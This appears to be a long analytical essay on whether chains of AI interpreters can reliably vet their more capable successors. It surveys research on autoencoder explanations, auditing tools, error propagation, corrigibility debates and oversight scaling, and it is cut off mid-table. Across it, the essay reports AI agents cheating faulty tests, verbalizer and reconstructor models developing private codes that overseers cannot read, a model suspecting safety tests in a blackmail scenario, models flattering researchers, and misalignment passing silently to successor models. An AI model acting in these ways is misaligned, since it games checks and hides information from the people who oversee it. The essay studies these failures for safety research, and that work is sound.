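A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time, and 1 is perfect. The system scores about 0.3 or 0.4 with the summaries alone, and the finished versions score 0.6 to 0.8.

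### Why variance explained is not an accuracy rate

A score of 0.7 means that the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the mean, which is different from being "70% correct". The training never compares the explanation with what the target was doing.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly. Similarly, someone at a party can point out the right man as "the doctor in the grey suit" even if he is a dentist. The verbalizer gets its reward if the reconstructor finds the right activation, whether or not the description is accurate.

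In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from an autoencoder released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score mostly reflects the gist of an explanation.

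Dingeto also ran tests in small artificial settings where the right answers were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer used wording that was false as English but that the reconstructor had learned to decode. A separately trained reconstructor could recover much less information from it. This would be a serious failure in a chain, because people would read the wording as ordinary English.

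Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own systems and found little sign of them. Translating the explanations into French or shuffling their paragraphs barely affected the score. This is reassuring about the Claude versions, but paraphrasing would not necessarily expose a code that depends on a false fact, because a good paraphrase keeps the fact.

### False claims in the explanations

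Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check some claims directly against the target's input text. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which gave some reason to expect training to reduce the share of false claims, but the effect was noisy and evidently too weak to do so.

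Most of the false claims were related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations and other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for themes and give more weight to claims that recur. They tested these rules only on claims about the text, and had no way to check them on claims about what the model was thinking.

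Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured error rates for the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and a single explanation gave three other names.

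These figures somewhat overstate the rate of falsehood, because a claim with "no support in the text" may correctly report something the model inferred or expected to come next. An interpreter can also get most of its details wrong and still convey what matters. From the explanation alone, another AI system could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

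Lek and colleagues then used the same method to train their own autoencoders on three open models. Unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed flat on Claude models. The results need not conflict, because the two groups used different targets and judges, but neither group found that more training made the explanations more truthful.

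Other changes to the training do help. Lek and colleagues replaced the single reconstructed activation with a range of activations that would fit the explanation. This lowered the share of unsupported claims on all three models, for example from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, with little loss of usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. They also found that some abilities peak early. Over the first 100 rounds of training, explanations became better at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem, but after that they got worse while reconstruction continued to improve.

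### A miss that the target's own words exposed

Anthropic has a safety test of whether a model will resort to blackmail, in which the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a rare chance to check the autoencoder's output against a known answer.

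They explained the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response, and counted the response as suspicious if any explanation mentioned a test. By this measure, the model suspected a test less often than it openly said it did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands. But even the explanations of activations right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so reading more activations might not have solved the problem.

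In other tests, the autoencoder measured a rate of suspicion above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, which should have reduced suspicion, the measured rate fell or stayed the same. They advise using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test. Using interpreters in a chain requires that estimate, because a low reading may mean either that there was nothing to find or that the interpreter missed it.

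### When experts provide the answers

Another way to score an interpreter is to check whether it agrees with human experts. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a research agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published analyses. In each analysis, experts had identified the parts of a language model that carry out some task, and the agent had to work out what each part does. It ran about 14 experiments of its own per part, and GPT-5 compared its answers with the published ones.

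The agent seemed to do fairly well, but Haklay and colleagues found reasons to distrust the score. One of the tasks is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude could list the parts involved from the published analysis, without running an experiment. Its output during the task never mentioned that analysis, and its answers were imperfect, so the results did not reveal this prior knowledge.

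To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into them. Accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The agent was evidently using the evidence, but with less noise the researchers could not tell whether it was relying on memory or inferring the answer from the noisy data.

The experts' answers had problems too. Published work had described one part of a model as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them. An interpreter that correctly disagreed with the label would have been marked wrong. Because memorised answers inflate an interpreter's score and faulty expert answers can lower it, the rate at which it disagrees with experts is not its error rate.

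As an alternative that needs no expert, the researchers swapped the weights of two parts that supposedly do the same job and measured how much the model's output changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the parts for the Mary and John task scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings scored −0.28. The method tests whether the agent has grouped the right parts, but not whether it has described their job correctly.

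### Convincing explanations of nothing

Méloux and colleagues ran their own version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier could distinguish positive from negative reviews better than chance, because a random network still passes on traces of the words it receives. This showed that the information was present in the network, but did not show that the network uses it.

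Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on randomised copies of the model and checking whether the real model gives a clearly stronger result. Only 20 copies are needed for the conventional 5% threshold. This tests an interpretability method for false alarms, and it takes little enough computation to become routine at every link of a chain.

A possibly deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence equally well, and measuring an error rate at one link would not remove it. Neural networks often have more than one mechanism that can produce the same behaviour. If researchers switch one off, another may take over, making the first appear to do nothing. In a chain where A interprets B, A could correctly report a harmless mechanism in B but miss a harmful one that produces the same answers in every test. Counting A's false claims would then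 give an error rate of zero despite the omission.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose by itself. They ran models on real user conversations, picked out responses that seemed odd, and had an AI agent change the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

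Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effects of prompt changes. They showed Opus a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also use one of the tools. None of them improved its predictions over the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools. Three of the researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

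The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the autoencoder stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This helps to explain why the same tools do better with planted behaviours. If someone has trained a model to keep a secret word, the word may turn up in its activations when nobody has mentioned it, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the conversation itself, where it doesn't stand out.

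The tools may still be useful in a chain. Opus could read the whole conversation, which may have told it most of what there was to know, and some outcomes may be impossible to predict without trying them. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools change anything, since that would have come close to running the experiment and reading off the answer, but a real interpreter could run it. The researchers see the result mainly as a warning about harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour, which no simple experiment can answer.

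### Which numbers fit the product formula

None of these measurements is a value of ε, so none can go directly into the formula. The miss rates from AuditBench come closest, because the earlier conversion can turn them into ε. The table assumes, as before, that 10% of candidates are flawed and that people wrongly reject 5% of sound ones. It also assumes that people reject a flawed model whenever one of the investigator's guesses is right.

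| AuditBench result | Behaviours missed | ε | Ten links: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool on its easier models (trained on documents, harsher training against confession) | 17.4% | 2.0% | 18% |
| Best tool, all models | 42.0% | 4.7% | 38% |
| Chat alone, all models | 64.5% | 7.0% | 52% |
| Average over tools, hardest group | 77.8% | 8.3% | 58% |

With no checks, ε would be 10% and the chain would fail 65% of the time. The best tool roughly halves ε, which helps, but a long chain needs an ε of 1% or less. The missing false-alarm rate also affects ε. If people wrongly rejected half of all sound models instead of 5%, ε with the best tool would be 8.5%, hardly better than with no checks.

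The miss rates in the table are measurements, but applying them to a chain is conjecture. Haiku 4.5 investigated Llama models less capable than itself, whereas an interpreter in a chain has to examine a more capable model. Most of the 14 behaviours also have no obvious bearing on a model's reliability as an interpreter. The most relevant is probably giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. Nobody has tested whether a model that does this would also give the researchers a flattering report on its successor.

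The other numbers cannot go into the formula even with assumptions like these. Variance explained measures reconstruction. The share of false claims is measured over individual statements, but a verdict may be correct despite many wrong details, or may depend on the one mechanism that the interpreter left out. The 4% and 1% false-alarm rates apply to transcripts, and agreement with experts depends on how good the experts' answers are. The study of natural behaviour measured how much the tools added to a prediction, so its null result does not imply that an interpreter would miss every natural flaw.

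The conversion also works in reverse. With the best tool's miss rate of 42% and the same 5% rate of wrongful rejections, ε would fall to 1% only if at most about one candidate in 45 were flawed before checking.

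## Whether an error passes to the next generation

The argument that small errors multiply assumes that no later link removes a flaw that an earlier one missed. A flawed B would then lead to a flawed C, C to a flawed D, and so on up to the system that people finally rely on. But C may be sound even though B could not check it, or a later model may find the flaw and help people repair it. Flaws could also get worse along the chain if each flawed interpreter lets through a model worse than itself.

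A flaw in one interpreter can also let a different flaw through in the next. Suppose B cannot recognise the mechanism a model uses to tell a test from real work. C has that mechanism and behaves more honestly in tests than elsewhere. B approves C, and C then reports on D. C's flaw is different from B's, but B would probably have caught it if B had been sound.

### A chain that can recover

The simplest way to allow for repair is to treat every model as either sound or flawed. If the current interpreter is sound, the next model is flawed with probability ε. If the current interpreter is flawed, the next model is sound with probability *r*, the repair rate. (In the formula for ε, the same letter stood for wrongful rejections.) Writing *f*ₙ for the share of chains whose newest model is flawed after *n* links,

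*f*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *f*ₙ) × ε + *f*ₙ × (1 − *r*)

Starting from a sound model, the flawed share rises until as many chains recover at each link as go wrong. That happens at

*f* = ε / (ε + *r*)

With ε at 2% and *r* at 20%, the share of chains with a flawed model levels off at about 9%, or 91 out of 1,000. The next link then spoils about 18 of the 909 sound models (2%) and repairs about 18 of the 91 flawed ones (20%), so the share stays the same.

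| Repair rate, with ε at 2% | Flawed after 10 links | Flawed after 50 links | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 64% | 100% |
| 5% | 15% | 28% | 29% |
| 20% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Repair helps a chain of 50 links much more than a chain of ten. At a repair rate of 5%, it hardly helps a ten-link chain, because most flaws have had only a few links to disappear in. Even at 20%, a flaw lasts five generations on average. That may be acceptable if only the last model matters, but not if developers give earlier models important work.

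The levelling off is a mathematical result, and nobody has measured *r*. The result assumes that a repaired chain is as good as one that never failed and that all flaws are equally easy to repair.

### How a flawed interpreter could spoil its successor

If one candidate in ten is again flawed, and B's flaw is that it approves everything, then C is as likely to be sound as any other candidate, so *r* is 90%. With ε at 2%, only about 2% of chains would have a flawed model in the long run. A merely careless interpreter removes one check from the chain, but it doesn't select for flawed successors.

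For *r* to be as low as 20%, B has to favour flawed models. Out of 1,000 candidates, it might approve all 100 flawed ones and only 25 of the 900 sound ones. But then it would reject 875 candidates, whereas the sound interpreter in the earlier example rejected 125. People who had seen one in eight candidates fail for years would presumably investigate if seven in eight failed.

A flaw could persist without such a warning if most of the candidates already had it. If 80% of them did, *r* would be 20% even if B approved everything, and the rejection rate would look fine. Candidates could easily share B's flaw, because the same company may build B and C by the same methods, so that whatever went wrong in B goes wrong in C too. B may also have written some of C's training data or helped to design it. Developers may even keep adjusting C until B approves, and a flawed B could then push a sound candidate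 towards its own flaw. Only the part that comes from B's checking is strictly inheritance, but the flaw harms the chain either way.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends a good deal on what else B does. If B only passes or rejects models that other people built by other means, flaws should often disappear by themselves. If B also helps make its successor, there is much less reason to expect that.

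### When each link makes the next one worse

In the two-state model, every sound interpreter has the same ε, but interpreters can get worse by degrees. B might miss somewhat more than A did and still count as sound, and C might miss more than B.

Suppose the first link has an error rate of 1% and each later link has twice the error rate of the one before it. The rates over six links are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, and the chance that at least one link fails is about 51%. If the rate stayed at 1%, that chance would be about 6%. Repairing 20% of the errors would not help much, since 43% of the chains would still end with a flawed model. A seventh link would raise the chance of failure to 82%. The doubling can't continue to an eighth link, because its error rate would be 128%.

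Real rates would stop doubling earlier unless something else changed too. If one candidate in ten is flawed, an interpreter that catches nothing has an ε of 10%, and missing more flaws can't raise it further. With the rates capped at 10%, the chance of a failure over six links is about 31%. To reach 32% at a single link, developers would also have to produce more flawed candidates, or the interpreters would have to start favouring them. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how little developers could learn about the sixth link from a good measurement at the first.

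### The case for repair

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (June 2017) gives the best-known argument for expecting errors to be repaired. It defines a corrigible AI broadly, as one that helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay in control. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so if an agent has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion will persist, and may grow if later agents also fail to pass on their values accurately. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want the rough version improved.

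Christiano concludes that developers only need to get close enough to corrigibility, and that corrigible systems will then tend to become more corrigible over time. If a series of AI systems designed their successors, a small error in one generation would do no lasting harm. Values might also drift as people combine agents into more powerful systems, but the combined system would keep correcting the drift unless it became large enough to destroy the system's corrigibility.

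That last condition matters for the two-state model because Christiano's argument supports a low ε better than a high *r*. It concerns small distortions that agents correct before they amount to a flaw. An agent that is no longer corrigible has no motive to correct anything, so the repair rate from that state could be close to zero. Christiano also grants that some small changes would be disastrous, that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of reliability, and that his reasoning is "not at all formal". An interpreter may also be willing to be corrected but unable to see the mechanism it is missing.

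Clymer similarly uses the image of a ball in a bowl. Each new generation works in somewhat different conditions from the last, which nudges the ball up the side. The ball rolls back as the AI agents find and fix what broke, unless the nudge is hard enough to send it over the edge. The agents would be varied enough to go wrong in different ways. They would question one another, run behavioural tests and use lie detectors that read activations. Clymer argues that if the agents look after their own safety as well as people would at one step, they should do so at the next, and so on by induction.

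This is a comparison with people, so it could be true even if both did badly. Clymer acknowledges that the bowl may not be there. A critic also asked what anyone would do after catching an AI scheming, since training against the evidence may remove only the evidence and not the scheming. Clymer suggested using one detection tool to check whether training against another had worked, but agreed that this would be tricky and take some paranoia.

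Yudkowsky compared Clymer's plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer agreed that control would be lost along the way, but replied that people at the start might still be right to trust the AI at the end, even though it could defy them if it wanted to. Justified trust is the correct standard for a chain of interpreters, since nobody expects A to be able to force C to report honestly.

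### Yudkowsky's objections to amplification

Yudkowsky had made a more detailed case against Christiano's plan in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about aligning advanced AI. The main objection is that a system made of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning as a whole.

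Yudkowsky imagines a bureaucracy of agents who each work for one day and pass messages to one another. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Together they are supposed to design something that needs an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them understands the method, so they can't tell whether the bureaucracy is using it for good or evil, and they can't act on their good intentions.

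Christiano agreed that such a group could end up running a harmful process without meaning to. But he thought misalignment arises only from particular pressures in a system. His plan was to build weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that do not add any, and repeat. The two disagreed about whether people can break up difficult thinking in this way, and Christiano wanted to settle the question by experiment.

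The objection applies directly to interpreters as well. A may be honest and careful, but that does not help it repair a flaw in a part of B that it does not understand.

Yudkowsky also points out that it is easier to check that a program does what people asked than to check that it does nothing else. Anyone can run a program to see whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to rule out that it also manipulates the computer's memory to send phone signals. Christiano proposed having a smarter agent examine the weaker one with some insight into its thinking, and admitted that the whole approach would probably fail if this proved impossible. In a chain of interpreters, the weaker model examines the stronger one, so his answer doesn't directly apply.

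A third worry is about copies of copies. Christiano's method trains models to imitate people, and then to imitate groups of those imitations. Yudkowsky wanted to know how fast the original people's goodness would wear off as the imitations became less exact. Christiano expected the imitations to make mistakes "all over the place", and hoped to set up the system so that the mistakes made it less competent but not malicious. That would not be enough for interpreters, because an incompetent interpreter is also flawed.

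### Wentworth and the two Godzillas

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects to any use of one AI to restrain another, and compares it to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that people turn to an AI checker because they can't see the relevant problems themselves, so if the checker fails, they have no way to notice and recover. If they had a better way to detect misalignment in the newer system, they would already have used it on the older one.

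An engineer at a data storage company disagreed. Storage devices constantly make errors, and newer ones use hardware with higher error rates, but error-correcting codes make the whole system reliable. If the older AI can only switch the newer one off, people are no worse off when the older AI fails than if they had never used it. The engineer also thought that a parent could be well-meaning but incompetent and its child capable but misaligned, in which case the child might well fail a test that the parent had passed.

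Wentworth replied that error-correcting codes rest on a solid mathematical theory of information, and that alignment has no comparable theory. Extra safeguards reduce the risk only if they don't create new ways to fail. Wentworth objected mainly to making an AI checker the primary means of safety, and less to AI systems that assist human researchers.

Both are partly right. The engineer's off switch is much like the B that approves everything, whose failure removes one check from the chain and leaves *r* at 90%. But people in a chain treat a pass as a reason to trust the next model with more. If they would have been more cautious without the check, a failed check does leave them worse off. Wentworth's point about noticing is also right, since a chain can recover by luck without anyone knowing it had gone wrong.

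### Flaws that repair never reaches

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a reply to Christiano's argument, accepts that developers and a helpful AI would fix many faults. It predicts that they would quickly fix all the faults they can detect and then run out of things to learn from, while the important faults remained.

The essay's example is a cargo ship. The builder can test it on a lake as often as necessary, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon get rid of leaks and drag. The remaining work is predicting how the ocean differs from the lake, which more lake tests do not help with. A builder who makes changes until each problem goes away, without understanding the cause, has no hope of getting this right. According to the essay, machine learning now works roughly this way, because the easiest way to remove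 bad behaviour is to train against examples of it.

The essay argues that a helpful AI would not change this much, since the AI too would be guessing about conditions it had not yet met. The essay considers this route to safe AI almost certain to fail. It bases that estimate on imagined ways an AI could pass every test and still go wrong later, and acknowledges that this method could overestimate the risk. It also accepts that each repair helps a little.

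To put numbers on the prediction, suppose that some flaws are harder to repair than others. ε is still 2%, but half of the new flaws are visible and have a 40% chance of repair at each link, while the other half are never repaired. The average repair rate for new flaws is 20%, as before. After ten links, about 12% of chains have a flawed model, compared with 8% when every flaw had the same 20% chance of repair. After 50 links, the share is about 40%, compared with 9%, and it keeps rising instead of levelling off. A high repair rate for known faults is therefore weak evidence that a long chain will be free of flaws, unless there is reason to think that hidden faults get repaired too.

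### Learning from an unreliable overseer

Experiments have studied processes that resemble inheritance, but none used interpreters, and none had one model approve or reject the next.

A small project funded by Christiano took the code from the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification and made the overseer fail some of the time, to test whether the failures would grow or shrink as the cycle repeated. On easy tasks, a tiny model learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. The researcher found little else of use, partly because of mistakes in the experiments, and left the field before running larger ones.

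A likely explanation is that the failures were scattered. A model that is shown the right answer most of the time learns it and treats the rest as noise. If the overseer had always made the same mistake in the same place, the model would presumably have learned the mistake. An interpreter with a blind spot makes consistent mistakes like this, so the result is encouraging mainly for random ones.

### Traits that pass through training data

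Experiments on training data are relevant when B helps to make C. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up a trait from the teacher even when the outputs have nothing to do with that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes their finding that the student takes on the teacher's preferences, and even its misalignment, after researchers have filtered out every meaningful trace of the trait. The effect requires both models to start from the same base.

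Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and had that copy produce the numbers for the next copy. At each generation, they asked the model to choose an animal.

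The first model mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 55.6% after one generation of numbers and 21.1% after ten, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The trait faded, but none of the three lineages lost it. The first step caused by far the largest drop. After that, each generation lost about a tenth of what remained, and the losses got smaller. Ten generations are too few to show whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

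Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction typical of owl-loving models. The tenth generation still had more than half of the first generation's shift. When they removed the standard instructions used throughout training, the tenth model stopped mentioning owls, but the shift remained on every prompt. Adding the tenth model's shift to the activations of an untouched copy of the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the instructions.

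The tenth model could have passed a purely behavioural test, whereas an interpreter with access to its activations could have found a trace of the trait. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and had the original owl-loving models to compare with. Directions they built without those models had become much less reliable by the tenth generation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* offers a way round this, which is to train a student on several different datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that they all produce. This method requires no knowledge of the trait, and a developer could use it to check how B's data was changing C.

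The three lineages are not typical. Vo and colleagues picked two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. The filter removed about 98% of the answers from two of eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and a lineage with few surviving answers did not pass on the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons for doubt. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depended on the size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the student was given. In one test, a student that should have picked up a liking for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in only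 12.9% with no instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%. Developers who train all of a large model's weights may therefore face little risk from this route. A more capable generation will probably also have a new base, which makes transfer through number sequences less likely.

Ordinary text is a more obvious route, because it can openly express the trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a superstitious faith in luck, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' writing. The traits mostly faded or held steady, in one case for at least 20 cycles. A trait clearly grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs where the models wrote free-form documents. When one did, the writing usually deteriorated, and the model that believed in luck ended up producing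 little except lucky emojis.

The exception was a method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Roe and colleagues always marked the newest model's answers as better and kept training the same weights from one cycle to the next. Several traits then grew steadily, and some reached an extreme. When the researchers instead started each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly stopped.

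These experiments are the nearest thing to evidence on when a flaw persists and when it gets worse. In most of them, the traits persisted or faded without anyone trying to remove them. The traits grew when training rewarded them and each round continued from the previous model's weights. A developer who trained C from B's weights and used B's approval as the reward would be doing something similar, though no one has tested whether a flaw in interpreting would behave like a trait such as a belief in luck.

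### Cheating learned from teammates

A model can also pick up a habit by seeing it, without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

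Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round 33% cheated, even though the file was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Only the teams had been told that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see, and Vaid traced the increase to that sentence. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

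Teammates did influence cheating later on. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to stop them from cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were doing the same job side by side, while in a chain B judges C, and C need never see how B works. But people would naturally give C the earlier reports as examples of good ones. If B had cut corners and people had accepted the result, C would be in much the same position as the agents with the shared file. It seems sensible to keep those reports from C until it has done its own examination, which would have almost no downside. The effect of a single sentence is also a reason to be careful when comparing links, since a small change in an interpreter's instructions could alter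 ε more than a change of generation does.

### Repairing faults that people have found

The best evidence that AI systems can carry out repairs comes from Anthropic, which had AI systems try to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception. Each failure had a benchmark for testing proposed fixes. The best methods substantially reduced the failures, and they still worked on a benchmark the AI systems had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

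The larger models are especially relevant because a chain needs repairs that also work on more capable systems. If B's successors inherited a fault of this kind and someone noticed it, there is now good reason to think AI systems could help remove it. But the AI researchers started with a named fault and a way to measure it. A flaw that gets through a link is one the interpreter missed, so they couldn't start work on it until a later interpreter or a person found it.

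## Many small steps or a few large ones

If each new model is only slightly more capable than the interpreter that checks it, flaws should be easier to catch at the first attempt. But the total capability gap between the first interpreter and the final system is fixed, so smaller steps mean more links in the chain, and each link is another chance to fail.

### Why the best number can lie in between

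Suppose that a check between equally capable models goes wrong 1% of the time, and that a capability gap adds error in proportion to its square, so half the gap adds a quarter as much error. If one link spans the whole gap and adds 16 percentage points, it fails 17% of the time. Splitting the gap equally between two links gives each an error rate of 5%, and the chain fails 9.8% of the time. With four links at 2% each, the chain fails 7.8% of the time. The failure rate rises to 9.6% with eight links. With sixteen it reaches 15.7%, because by then almost all of each link's error is the 1% that doesn't depend on the gap.

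The result is different if the added error is proportional to the gap. Each of the four links then has a 5% error rate, and the chain fails 18.5% of the time, more often than the single leap. The four small gaps together add as much error as the one large gap, and each link also has its own 1% error rate. Extra links therefore help only if large gaps are disproportionately hard to check.

### Elo ratings for overseers

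In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used measurements to try to find the best number of steps. They studied nested scalable oversight, which has the same structure as a chain of interpreters but allows any method of oversight. In their experiments, an overseer (the "Guard") played games against an adversary (the "Houdini") that tried to get past it.

They rate the players with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating, *G*, and the adversary's rating, *H*:

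p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The researchers fitted two ratings for each model in each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, to the results of matches between all pairs of models. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

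Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. They found roughly this pattern in a counting game with a known winning strategy, although some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern. The slope of the rising line is the most important part for a chain, because it is the number of points a model gains in each role for every extra point of general ability.

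They calculate a chain's chance of success as follows.

1. Divide the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model into *n* equal steps.
2. Use the formula to find the first overseer's chance of beating an adversary one step above it.
3. Treat a model at that level as the next trusted overseer, and find its chance against an adversary one step further up. Continue to the final model.
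4. Multiply the chances together, since the overseer has to win every time.
5. Do this for every *n* from 1 to 20 and keep the best.

### Two worked cases

Let *g* be the general gap, the difference in general ability between the final model and the first overseer. Let *d* be the domain gap, which is the final model's rating as an adversary minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If both slopes are 1, the adversary's lead is the same at every step:

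lead = *d* − *g* + *g*/*n*

The first part, *d* − *g*, is the lead an adversary would have over an overseer of equal general ability. The second part, *g*/*n*, is what it gains from being one step ahead. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

P(*n*) = [1 + 10<sup>(*d* − *g* + *g*/*n*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>

The table applies this to two cases with the same general gap of 500 points.

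| Steps | Domain gap 300: each step | Domain gap 300: whole chain | Domain gap −500: each step | Domain gap −500: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 60.6% | 13.5% | 99.4% | 97.4% |

In the first case, a single step leaves the overseer 300 points behind. With two steps it is 50 points behind at each step, and with three it is 33 points ahead at each step. But winning three times in a row at 54.8% is less likely than winning twice at 42.9%, so two steps are best.

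A domain gap of −500 means that the final model, despite its greater general ability, is 500 points worse at getting past an overseer than the first overseer is at stopping an adversary. This second case is easy because the game heavily favours the overseer. Between models of equal general ability, the overseer leads by 1,000 points, compared with only 200 in the first case. As the steps shrink towards zero, its chance of winning each one therefore approaches 99.7%, compared with 76% in the first case. Choosing the best number of steps raises the chance of success by about three percentage points in either case, while the difference between the two games changes it by almost 80.

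Engels and colleagues also derived the best number of steps at the extremes, again with both slopes equal to 1. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number approaches *g* × ln(10)/400. For a gap of 500 this is 2.9, which fits the three steps in the table. This is about one step per 174 points, however large the total gap. Across a step of that size, the error rate is roughly 2.7 times what it would be between equals.

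They proved that one step is best if an overseer and an adversary of equal capability have an even chance of winning, or if the game strongly favours the adversary. For example, with both gaps at 500, one step succeeds 5.3% of the time and two steps succeed 3.7% of the time. Intermediate models therefore help only if the designer has a method that favours the overseer over an equally capable adversary.

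Even the easy case looks less reassuring if developers need a new chain for every generation of products. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life as the time until the chance of having had no failure drops to 50%, assuming any failure is permanent. If each chain has a 97.6% chance of success, the half-life is about 28 chains.

### Estimates from four games

Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games, mostly between February and April 2025. They then estimated the chance of success for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

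| Game | Overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
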